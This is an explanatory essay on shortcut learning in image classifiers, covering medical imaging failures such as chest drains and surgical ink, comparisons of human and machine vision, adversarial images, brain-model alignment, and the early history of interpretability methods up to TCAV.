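Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. He then checked every collapsed lung in the test set and found that 80% had a drain.

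| Collapsed lungs in the test | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The overall score mostly reflects patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated. The network did much worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. As Zech and colleagues warned, a network that relies on drains could miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a drain.

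Oakden-Rayner and colleagues didn't remove drains from the images, so the gap could have other causes, such as untreated collapses being harder to see. The same study found that a network for hip fractures detected 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of subtle ones, a difference that can be explained without a shortcut. But *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance on NIH images and on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, fell when the researchers excluded images with drains.

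A newer model shows a smaller gap. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested MedCLIP, a medical model related to CLIP and trained on X-rays and written reports. After they fitted a new last layer to the NIH images, its AUC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without. MedCLIP may still use drains, however. Unlike the 2019 study, this one also sorted the X-rays without a collapsed lung by whether they had a drain. If each AUC compares only images within one of these groups, a network could raise its score by the same amount for every image with a drain without changing either AUC. The drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung also came from another network. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five unusual images and found that three labelled "no drain" contained one.

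### Surgical ink beside moles

The skin cancer study *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) isolated a shortcut much more clearly. It tested a network that could already be sold in Europe as a medical device. The network's developers had trained it on more than 120,000 close-up images of skin growths. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, then drew on the skin beside them with a violet surgical marker and photographed them again. They also cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

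| Photographs | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles correctly cleared | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| With ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink increased the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. Since the moles were the same, differences between patients can't explain the change. The AUC fell much less because it depends only on how the network ranks the images. Ink generally raised the melanoma scores, which pushed many harmless moles over the network's fixed threshold but left most of them below the melanomas. Reporting only the AUC would have hidden most of the problem.

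The researchers suggested that the network had learned to associate ink with melanoma because doctors had marked more of the melanomas in its training images, but they didn't examine those images to check. The network also did better on the cropped photographs than on the ones without ink, so cropping did more than undo the effect of the ink. Other parts of the surrounding skin may have misled the network, or it may have benefited from a closer view of the mole.

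### Cues that people cannot see

A doctor can remove ink from a photograph, but some cues are invisible, like the traces cameras leave in ordinary photographs. Scanners and their settings affect an X-ray's brightness and contrast, and hospitals often use different machines for sicker patients. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024), Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues tested how much a network could learn from such differences by randomly shuffling the pixels of every image. Shuffling preserves the number of pixels of each brightness but removes the shape of the lungs, so the X-ray looks like static.

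The researchers trained one network on normal images and another on shuffled ones, and tested both on images from the same source as the training images and from a different source. The table shows their AUCs.

| Training images | Normal, same source | Shuffled, same source | Normal, other source | Shuffled, other source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays from Boston) | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
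| CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Lung CT scans | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

A network trained to detect COVID-19 could score 0.80 on images whose pixels had been randomly shuffled. Shuffling preserves overall brightness, which might carry some real medical information, since disease can make a lung look whiter. But networks trained on shuffled images did little better than guessing on images from other sources, so most of what they had learned was specific to the source of their training images.

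Ong Ly and colleagues used these results to predict how a normal network would do elsewhere:

expected AUC = normal AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5.

For COVID-19 this gives 0.69, much closer to the actual 0.64 than the original 0.99. For CheXpert it gives 0.72, which is further from the actual 0.77 than the original 0.79. Across all their data, which also included heart recordings, lung sounds and medical notes, the uncorrected scores were too high by 0.20 on average and the corrected ones too low by 0.04. The formula assumes that a normal network relies on these cues as much as a network that has nothing else to use, which may not be true.

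Auditors usually look for hidden failures by comparing groups of patients in the hospital's records. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this method can't reveal failures caused by image properties that nobody recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes a similar argument about traces of the hospital and the patient's care.

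### Traits of the patient, and corrections that do not travel

Networks can also identify patients' sex and race from brain scans, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, although clinicians generally can't find features that would let them do so reliably. If a disease is more common in one group in the training data, a network might use these traits to predict it.

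Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR to detect three conditions or the absence of any finding. They could predict patients' age, sex and race from what the networks had learned by fitting a new last layer. The networks' error rates also differed between groups. For a typical network, the share of enlarged hearts missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Networks that carried more information about a trait tended to have larger gaps in error rates, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the examples the study reports. This suggests that the networks used the traits as shortcuts but doesn't prove it, since a network can carry information about a trait without using it.

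Several remedies, including group DRO, nearly closed the gaps on MIMIC-CXR with little loss of overall accuracy. Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks that were more accurate on MIMIC-CXR were also more accurate there, much as Miller and colleagues had found with ordinary photographs. But the networks with the smallest gaps on MIMIC-CXR often did not have the smallest gaps at the other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of condition and trait, networks with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger ones elsewhere.

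Moving a classifier to a new hospital can change its error rates more for some groups than for others. One network trained on CheXpert classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, this error became 3.9 percentage points more common for women but only 0.8 points more common for men. A correction that balances the errors for one hospital's patients and machines cannot account for such a change in advance.

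On average, choosing the networks that carried the least information about a trait worked better than choosing those with the smallest gap at the original hospital. But Yang and colleagues caution against removing every link to a trait. Sex, for example, affects the risk of breast cancer, so a network that uses it isn't necessarily taking a shortcut. Reducing the gaps also made some networks' probabilities less accurate for particular groups.

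### Foundation models and requirements for outside testing

Newer medical systems often use foundation models, large networks trained on broad data for many tasks. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested two of them, ELIXR-B and Ark+. They used an image generator to add signs of one disease to X-rays of healthy people, and both models gave higher scores to diseases the researchers had not added. Adding a lung mass raised Ark+'s scores for all the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers concluded that the models treat signs of one disease as evidence of others because sick patients often have several.

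The image generator makes this hard to interpret. When used to add another disease, it also enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of the images for most diseases, so a higher score for an enlarged heart may have been correct. Enlarged hearts can't easily explain higher scores for a hernia, but the generator may also have made changes that the radiologists who checked its images could not see.

In June 2024, Yang and colleagues wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test medical AI at outside hospitals and relied on the developers' own assessments. They called for hospitals to keep measuring a product's accuracy, overall and for each group of patients, after they start using it. Zech and colleagues had recommended trying such systems on new patients at many hospitals, in the situations where doctors would use them. These trials would include patients with an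 untreated collapsed lung, whom tests on archived X-rays can easily underrepresent. They would also show whether the system helps doctors make better diagnoses, which the AUC of a network working alone can't measure.

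## Comparisons with human vision and the argument about understanding

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from their attacks that image classifiers do not learn the "true underlying concepts" behind their labels. Later findings about backgrounds, textures and hospital markings seemed to support this. The argument has four steps:

1. A system that understood what it was classifying would generalise as intended, so it would also be right on unfamiliar kinds of images.
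2. Classifiers with excellent scores often fail on such images.
3. So these classifiers do not understand what they classify.
4. So their scores were not evidence of understanding.

The claim that the classifiers lack understanding follows from the previous two claims. The claim about their scores needs a further argument, because a false conclusion can still have evidence for it.

### What "understanding" has to mean

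One wrong answer does not rule out understanding, since people also make mistakes about images. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects faster in expected surroundings, although a missing background affects people's answers much less than it affects networks'. Understanding therefore has to be a matter of degree, and how much a classifier understands also depends on what the word means.

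"Understanding" could mean robust recognition, which is naming objects correctly despite changes that leave the object the same. If so, shortcut learning does show that a classifier's understanding is limited, but this is a modest conclusion. Robust recognition includes good generalisation by definition, and tests with new backgrounds, cameras and hospitals show that many classifiers generalise less well than their benchmark scores suggested. These results apply only to the models and changes that researchers tested.

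Understanding could also mean recognising objects in roughly the way people do. Failures on unusual images are only indirect evidence about this. A system could generalise well by a method unlike a person's, so researchers have to compare networks with people directly.

Understanding could also mean having a concept of the object, such as knowing that a rubber duck looks like a duck but isn't one. A classifier that can only choose a label can't express this difference, so labelling tests can't show whether it has the concept.

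### What a score is evidence of

A good score supports a claim more strongly when the score would be less likely if the claim were false. Suppose a developer thinks a new bird classifier is equally likely to be guessing, relying on the background or relying on the bird. It scores 95% on an i.i.d. test like Waterbirds, where a rule based on the background also scores 95%. This practically rules out guessing. If the other two possibilities are equally likely to produce the score, the probability that the classifier relies on the bird rises from one third to one half. Testing on more images from the same source would hardly raise it further, because both rules do about equally well on them.

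Suppose the developer then reverses the backgrounds. A classifier that relies on the bird has a 90% chance of passing this test, and one that relies on the background has a 1% chance. If the classifier passes, the probability that it relies on the bird rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.01), or about 99%.

High benchmark scores were therefore some evidence of understanding, but a model could also get them by using a shortcut that worked on the same images. Miller and colleagues found that models with better scores usually did better on new photographs too, which counts against the claim that the scores were no evidence at all.

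Geirhos and colleagues make a related distinction between performance on a dataset and the ability the dataset is supposed to measure. A lookup table could reproduce ImageNet's labels, so reproducing them matters only as a stand-in for object recognition. One way to check whether a dataset measures an ability is to test a model that clearly lacks it. BagNets provided such a test for overall shape, and other researchers found that programs could answer questions about a film without access to the film. When such a model scores well, a high score from another model is weak evidence of the ability, though the other model may still have it.

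### Morgan's Canon for machine learning

Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart slightly different colours, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint on the walls, and once the researchers controlled for smell, the ability disappeared. The story is a scientist's recollection, not a published experiment, but it illustrates a common mistake. People assume that an animal or a network that performs like a person uses the same method, because they find it hard to imagine solving a difficult task any other way.

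In 1903, the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for animal research, now called Morgan's Canon. Researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it fairly well. Geirhos and colleagues adapt the rule to machine learning, advising against crediting a model with a high-level ability for anything "which can be adequately explained by shortcut learning".

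This is a sensible default for someone who has only an i.i.d. score. It puts the burden of proof on those who claim an ability, but it doesn't show that the ability is absent. It also applies only when a shortcut "adequately" explains the result. A rule based on location explained how one network classified stars and moons, but it could not explain the convolutional network's success with randomly placed ones. Someone who answered every such result by suggesting another, unspecified shortcut would be making a claim that no test could refute.

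It is also unclear what counts as a lower process in a network. Detecting grass is plausibly simpler than recognising a cow, but combining thousands of patterns too faint for people to see may not be simpler than recognising a shape, even if networks learn to do it more easily.

People also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a student who learns a history chapter by rote and does better on a multiple-choice exam than a classmate who tried to understand it. Education researchers call this surface learning, and it tends to fail on essay questions. The exam result shows neither that the student understands history nor that the student is incapable of understanding it.

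### Performance and competence

The psychologist Chaz Firestone made a similar point about machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Competence is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Someone who makes a slip of the tongue still knows the grammar. Similarly, a network and a person may behave differently because one faces a limit that the other doesn't, not because they know different things.

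Eyesight is one such limit. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, point out that the changes in examples like the panda labelled "gibbon" are often too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. A network receives the exact pixel values, while a person sees only what the screen can display and the eye can detect. The fact that people still see a panda may therefore reveal little about how they classify animals.

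Firestone recommended making comparisons fairer by giving machines some human limits, giving people some machine limits, or adapting the task to each. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* adds that people get tired, which algorithms do not, and that people can't set aside their general knowledge when they do a narrow task.

Treating human vision as the standard for everything can also distort how researchers interpret results, as *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) shows with a case study. A recent example of the problem is the Neuroscience News headline *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026). The article describes an illusion that shifts spatial coordinates in primates' brains but not in vision networks. Resistance to the illusion is a "blind spot" only if the network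 is meant to see as primates do.

Networks can also have a competence that doesn't show in their answers, as Kirichenko and colleagues showed by retraining only the last layer on Waterbirds. Their experiment supported the distinction between competence and performance in that case. Without such evidence, the distinction could excuse any failure. It also does little to help a hospital, which needs a classifier to perform well on its own patients.

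### Real patterns or artefacts

The claim that classifiers fail to generalise "as intended" usually means that they don't generalise as people would. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner questioned whether human perception is the right standard. He argued that non-robust features, the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied, might be real features of the world that science could investigate or artefacts of how networks process data, and that researchers would need a theory of these artefacts to tell which.

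The distinction is difficult because a pattern can predict a label reliably without belonging to the object. A lens flare, for example, appears regularly in photographs and can help predict where the sun was, but it comes from the camera, not the scene. In some tasks, such as predicting how a protein folds, a good system may also need to use patterns that people cannot see. Geirhos and colleagues likewise acknowledge that in medicine the aim may be to improve on human judgement.

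If a classifier uses a real pattern that people can't see, calling its method a failure of understanding assumes that only human methods count as understanding. But this argument applies to only some adversarial examples. Nakkiran made others that contained nothing useful for classifying real photographs, and Li and colleagues found that non-robust features carried over poorly to other kinds of learning. Even where the argument applies, the classifier is still vulnerable to an attacker who can reverse the pattern.

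### Guessing what the machine saw

People might perceive more in adversarial images than they usually report. Zhou and Firestone tested this in eight online experiments with 1,800 people in all. In most of the experiments, they told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the machine's answer. The pictures came from published attacks, including the patterns and television static that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet.

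In Zhou and Firestone's first experiment, people saw a pattern with two labels, the network's own and one taken at random from another picture, and picked the network's label 74% of the time. In another, the researchers did not mention a machine and asked people what each picture was, with 48 labels to choose from. They reported that 90% of people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

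In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected that this way of counting exaggerates the agreement. Someone guessing at random among 48 labels would match the network on an average of one picture out of 48. A person who matched it on two therefore counted as agreeing with it, despite disagreeing on the other 46. So did half of those who matched it on exactly one. By this measure, 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. The table compares Zhou and Firestone's figures with the average agreement.

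| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, guess the machine's label out of 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, "What is this?" with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static, eight pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
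| Altered digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered three-dimensional objects | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

On every task, people agreed with the network more often than they would have by guessing, so the effect is real. But none of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels agreed with it on even half the pictures.

Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were making educated guesses from simple features such as colour. AlexNet had labelled one picture, a glowing orange curve, "volcano". The researchers replaced the random alternatives with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit an orange curve. Across ten pictures with four labels each, people agreed with AlexNet 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when the alternatives also fit the picture. Guessing would give 25%. AlexNet had chosen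 its labels over 999 alternatives with more than 99% confidence. When the researchers used different pictures that AlexNet had put in the same categories, agreement could fall below chance.

These results support a narrow form of Zhou and Firestone's claim. Many fooling images share some visible features with the category the network assigns them, but those features are seldom enough for a person to pick out that category.

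Zhou and Firestone also argue that a person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, while a classifier has to choose a label either way. A strange label is therefore weaker evidence that the classifier lacks a concept, although Nguyen and colleagues' retraining experiment showed that the lack of a "none of these" answer does not fully explain such labels.

### Altered photographs that mislead people

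Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to make adversarial examples that work on people. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer, so they searched for changes that fooled ten networks at once and relied on these changes also fooling people. Before the search, they added a layer to each network that blurs an image towards its edges, as the eye does. Firestone later recommended giving machines human limits such as this blurring.

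Each pixel changed by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps. The change was visible, but someone with time to look would still see the same thing in the picture. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by bursts of visual noise, and chose between two categories such as "cat" and "dog".

The changes might cause mistakes simply by making the picture harder to see. To test this, the researchers added the same pattern of changes to the photograph upside down. The upside-down pattern fooled two networks that had not been used to make the images less than 1.5% of the time, while the original pattern fooled them 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the original pattern than with the upside-down one. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, but less clear for spiders and snakes.

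The best evidence comes from trials in which both answers were wrong. A participant might see a picture of an aeroplane that the researchers had altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of images, people chose the targeted animal more often than chance, a preference that poor image quality could not produce.

People with unlimited time were generally not fooled by the adversarial examples. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's feedback connections, which have little time to act in a brief glimpse, may protect people. Alternatively, people may be vulnerable to other adversarial examples that researchers can't find using these networks.

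Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. In one experiment, they showed people two copies of a photograph, such as one of an omelette, with one copy altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some trials they asked which copy looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. People answered the two questions differently for the same pair, so they were not just picking the clearer or more distorted copy.

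When images were changed by only two brightness steps, people made the choice the attack predicted 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time. The effect on people is tiny but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the changes. People and networks apparently share some sensitivity to these patterns, but to very different degrees. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all adversarial patterns are meaningless to people, though it gives no reason to think that people would mistake the altered image of an omelette for a cat.

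### Failing on the same images

Two systems with equal accuracy can make completely different mistakes. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed measuring this with error consistency, which compares how often two systems are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the agreement expected by chance is

*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂),

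and the error consistency is

*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp),

where *c*_obs is the agreement they actually show. Suppose a person and a network are each right on 90% of the images. Chance predicts agreement on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of them. If they fail on exactly the same images, *κ* is 1. If they never fail on the same image, they agree on 80%, and *κ* is (0.80 − 0.82)/0.18 = −0.11. A comparison of accuracies would call them equal in both cases.

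Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found that the errors of convolutional networks were highly consistent with one another, even across different designs, but only slightly more consistent with people's errors than chance would predict. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) tested more models on 17 sets of altered or unusual images. The best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the sets. Their errors still differed from people's, though those of models trained on much larger collections of images were often closer.

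Later papers describe this trend differently. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, cite both studies when they say that networks' error patterns have come to resemble people's. Veerabadran and colleagues write that people make systematically different errors from machines. Both statements can be true, because the gap between networks' and people's errors can narrow and still be large.

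Low error consistency is good evidence that people and networks use different methods, provided the images are equally clear to both. High consistency would be weaker evidence that they use the same method, since some images are difficult for almost any method. Different errors also do not show that a network lacks robust recognition, because it could fail less often than people but on different images.

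Similar gains in accuracy can also have different causes. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* found that shading and shadows helped both people and networks recognise objects. These cues helped networks mostly with familiar viewpoints and people mostly with unusual ones, where an outline reveals little about an object's shape.

### Networks as models of the visual system

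Neuroscientists compare networks with brains more directly by showing the same images to a network and a monkey, and recording neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. They fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from the activity in one layer of the network, then test it on recordings not used for the fit. About a decade ago, networks that were better at naming objects also predicted these responses better, which suggested that brains and networks might recognise objects in similar ways.

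Linsley and colleagues report that this relationship has reversed. Among the networks that predicted the neurons best, the fit improved with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where the networks explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that, more accurate networks did worse. A second set of recordings showed a similar reversal across hundreds of publicly available networks. Of these, 111 were about as accurate as people on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per image, and four were more accurate. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

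Their third comparison used an online game called ClickMe, in which people marked the parts of a picture they thought were important for recognising the object. The researchers compared these marks with heatmaps of the networks' decisions. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched people best, and the match fell sharply among more accurate networks, which often used backgrounds or watermarks. Unlike the comparison with recordings from neurons, this one depends on gradient-based heatmaps, which have the weaknesses that Adebayo and colleagues found.

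The decline doesn't seem inevitable with deep networks. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to name objects while also matching people's ClickMe marks, the networks became better at predicting the neurons. They conclude that benchmark progress alone no longer produces better models of biological vision. This matters if understanding means recognising objects as primates do, but differing from primates doesn't make a more accurate network worse at recognition.

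How well a model predicts brain activity is also a score, and models can score well for different reasons. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* found that networks with different architectures predicted activity in human visual cortex equally well after training and fitting. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models looked equally good at predicting brain activity but differed when researchers used them to create images meant to control how strongly neurons fired. Controlling neurons is a harder test than predicting their activity, much as an o.o.d. test is harder than an i.i.d. one.

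*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) attributes the fit between networks and brains to texture-like representations that both have, and notes that better object recognition does not reliably improve the fit. Many researchers have instead taken a good score as a sign that networks and brains recognise objects by similar computations. If the study is right, a network could predict much of the brain's activity without representing an object's overall form, just as a BagNet can name most ImageNet photographs without doing so.

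Texture-like processing may not be peculiar to machines. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used neurons' responses to guide image-generating programs towards the images that each neuron responded to most. In earlier visual areas, neurons responded more strongly to images from a program that emphasised texture. Many neurons in the posterior inferotemporal cortex responded equally well to images that emphasised texture and images that emphasised objects, apparently because they were detecting small motifs common to both. Animals that recognise whole objects can therefore have many neurons that respond to local patterns, so finding such responses in a network doesn't show that it can't recognise whole objects.

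Other results suggest that the overlap goes beyond texture. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions of networks' responses to natural images and found that some of those shared by many networks related to what a picture is about. Hebart (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, compared 162 models and found that concepts drove the shared dimensions more than they drove dimensions specific to one model. Models with more shared dimensions were better at predicting both monkey neurons and people's judgements of which objects are similar, but accuracy did not explain which models had more of them. *MAME*, which studied altered images that people can't tell apart, found that people and models agreed more on high-level features than on low-level ones.

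These findings are hard to combine because the studies use different images, brain areas and measures. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, treats convergence between networks and brains as the default and asks where they diverge. Both similarities and differences are now well documented, so saying that networks do or don't see as people do means little without specifying the measure.

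Having a concept may also require more than vision. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, discusses evidence that monkeys can apply many picture-sorting rules to new examples, such as separating living things from objects, but fail with categories that depend on human culture. They behave more like networks trained only on images than like people. Monkeys can see, so failing to sort pictures by a human category may reflect a lack of human knowledge rather than a fault in vision.

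## How attention turned to the way models decide

Research on how models reach their decisions grew quickly after 2013. Researchers' writing from the time suggests that the discoveries about adversarial examples and shortcuts were only part of the reason. Medical researchers had already turned down accurate neural networks in the 1990s because they could not inspect them, and an influential study of the inside of an ImageNet network appeared shortly before Szegedy and colleagues' paper on adversarial examples.

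### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients.

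Their reason came from another method in the comparison, which was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have withheld that care.

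The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. But they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see, for example about pregnant women. They chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient and from a few pairs of facts:

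risk score = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

A doctor can view each *f* as a graph and redraw it if it makes no medical sense. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), a method that is much harder to inspect. The model again rated asthma as lowering the risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps also because those patients got faster or more intensive care.

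The asthma rule is a shortcut much like relying on chest drains to detect a collapsed lung, since both reflect how doctors treat patients. But the rule came from tables of patient data rather than images, and long before AlexNet it had led researchers to want models they could read.

### The reasons researchers gave

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus said they were motivated by scientific curiosity and the desire for better scores. They wrote that nobody clearly understood why networks like AlexNet worked so well, which reduced the search for better ones to trial and error. They traced strong responses inside a network back to the image patterns that had caused them. The resulting pictures showed that AlexNet's first layer largely missed patterns of medium fineness, so Zeiler and Fergus gave it smaller filters, placed closer together, and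 the network's accuracy improved.

In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus asked whether a network found the object or was "just using the surrounding context". They slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded how the output changed. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped and the top answer became "tennis ball", because the dog had a ball. They concluded from three such photographs that the network did locate objects, although one group of neurons they illustrated responded to the grass in the background. Two years earlier, Torralba and Efros had already voiced the suspicion that classifiers use backgrounds, so it did not depend on adversarial examples.

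In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made heatmaps from gradients. They wrote that it had become important to understand what convolutional networks captured because these networks were now the usual choice for large-scale recognition.

The US defence research agency DARPA funded the field and gave it a name. Its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, asked for systems that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". The intended users included an intelligence analyst deciding whether to follow up a program's recommendation. The introduction attributes the problem partly to AI's success, because the newer systems that worked well were opaque, unlike the older, less effective ones that could list their reasoning steps. It doesn't mention adversarial examples or shortcuts, but there is an indirect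 link, since the call cites Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME paper, which includes the husky example, as a promising direction. A year later, the programme's manager used slides with the same title to list questions that users should be able to answer, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" (Gunning, 2017).

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the best support for the claim. Lipton reviewed the reasons people gave for wanting interpretable models and traced them to a mismatch between performance on a test set and what matters in real use. He cited the asthma rule and adversarial examples. He pointed out that adversarial examples are not overfitting in the usual sense, since the classifiers do well on i.i.d. tests, but that they are still mistakes a person would not make. However, adversarial examples take up one paragraph in a list that also covers trust,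 the search for causes, fairness in lending and sentencing, and proposed European rules giving people a right to an explanation.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives a more precise account of when accuracy is not enough. In their view, some systems, such as postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied the problem so well that they trust the system anyway. An explanation is needed when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be measured. A missile's position may be uncertain by a known amount, but nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or write down everything that fairness requires. Shortcuts fit this description well, because the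 loss function rewards the right label and leaves out the reasons for it.

Some researchers treated adversarial examples and explanation as separate problems. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) reviewed 202 papers and divided trustworthiness into certification, which checks a product before its release, and explanation, which accounts for its behaviour afterwards. They discussed adversarial examples as a problem for certification and connected explanation with the European Union's data protection law.

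The discoveries about image classifiers strengthened an interest in how models decide that already had several sources. They added evidence that a network could score well on its test and still go wrong in ways its builders had not imagined. This made it harder to argue that a good score removed the need to explain how the network reached its answers.

### Drawing what a neuron responds to

Heatmaps mark parts of a single photograph, while other methods try to show what a network has learned in general. These methods soon revealed odd associations. In 2015, engineers at Google generated images that their network would label "dumbbell", and the dumbbells had a muscular arm attached. The network's training photographs apparently included few dumbbells without someone lifting them.

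Chris Olah and colleagues developed this approach in 2017 under the name feature visualisation. Their program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to

maximise over *x* [*a*(*x*) − *R*(*x*)],

where *a*(*x*) is the response of a chosen neuron to the image *x*, and *R*(*x*) is a penalty on unnatural images. The program also shifts or rotates the image slightly at each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up. The results look like eyes, fur or wheels, depending on the neuron.

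Without these restrictions, the same search tends to produce noisy patterns that mean nothing to people, like the static that Nguyen and colleagues evolved. The recognisable pictures are therefore partly a product of the penalties researchers choose. The pictures also show what excites a neuron most, which may differ from what it usually responds to. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) also criticises visualisation in general because the interpretation usually depends on the judgement of the people who invented the method.

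### Testing a concept by name

TCAV, published by Been Kim and colleagues in 2018, replaces that judgement with a number. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras:

1. The researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. A program records the activity that each picture causes in one layer of the network, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction *v* at right angles to the dividing boundary stands for "more striped".
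3. For each zebra photograph, the program calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score *h*. It would if ∇*h* · *v* is positive.
4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which it is positive.

The researcher repeats this with different random pictures and discards any concept whose score is no different from that of a meaningless direction.

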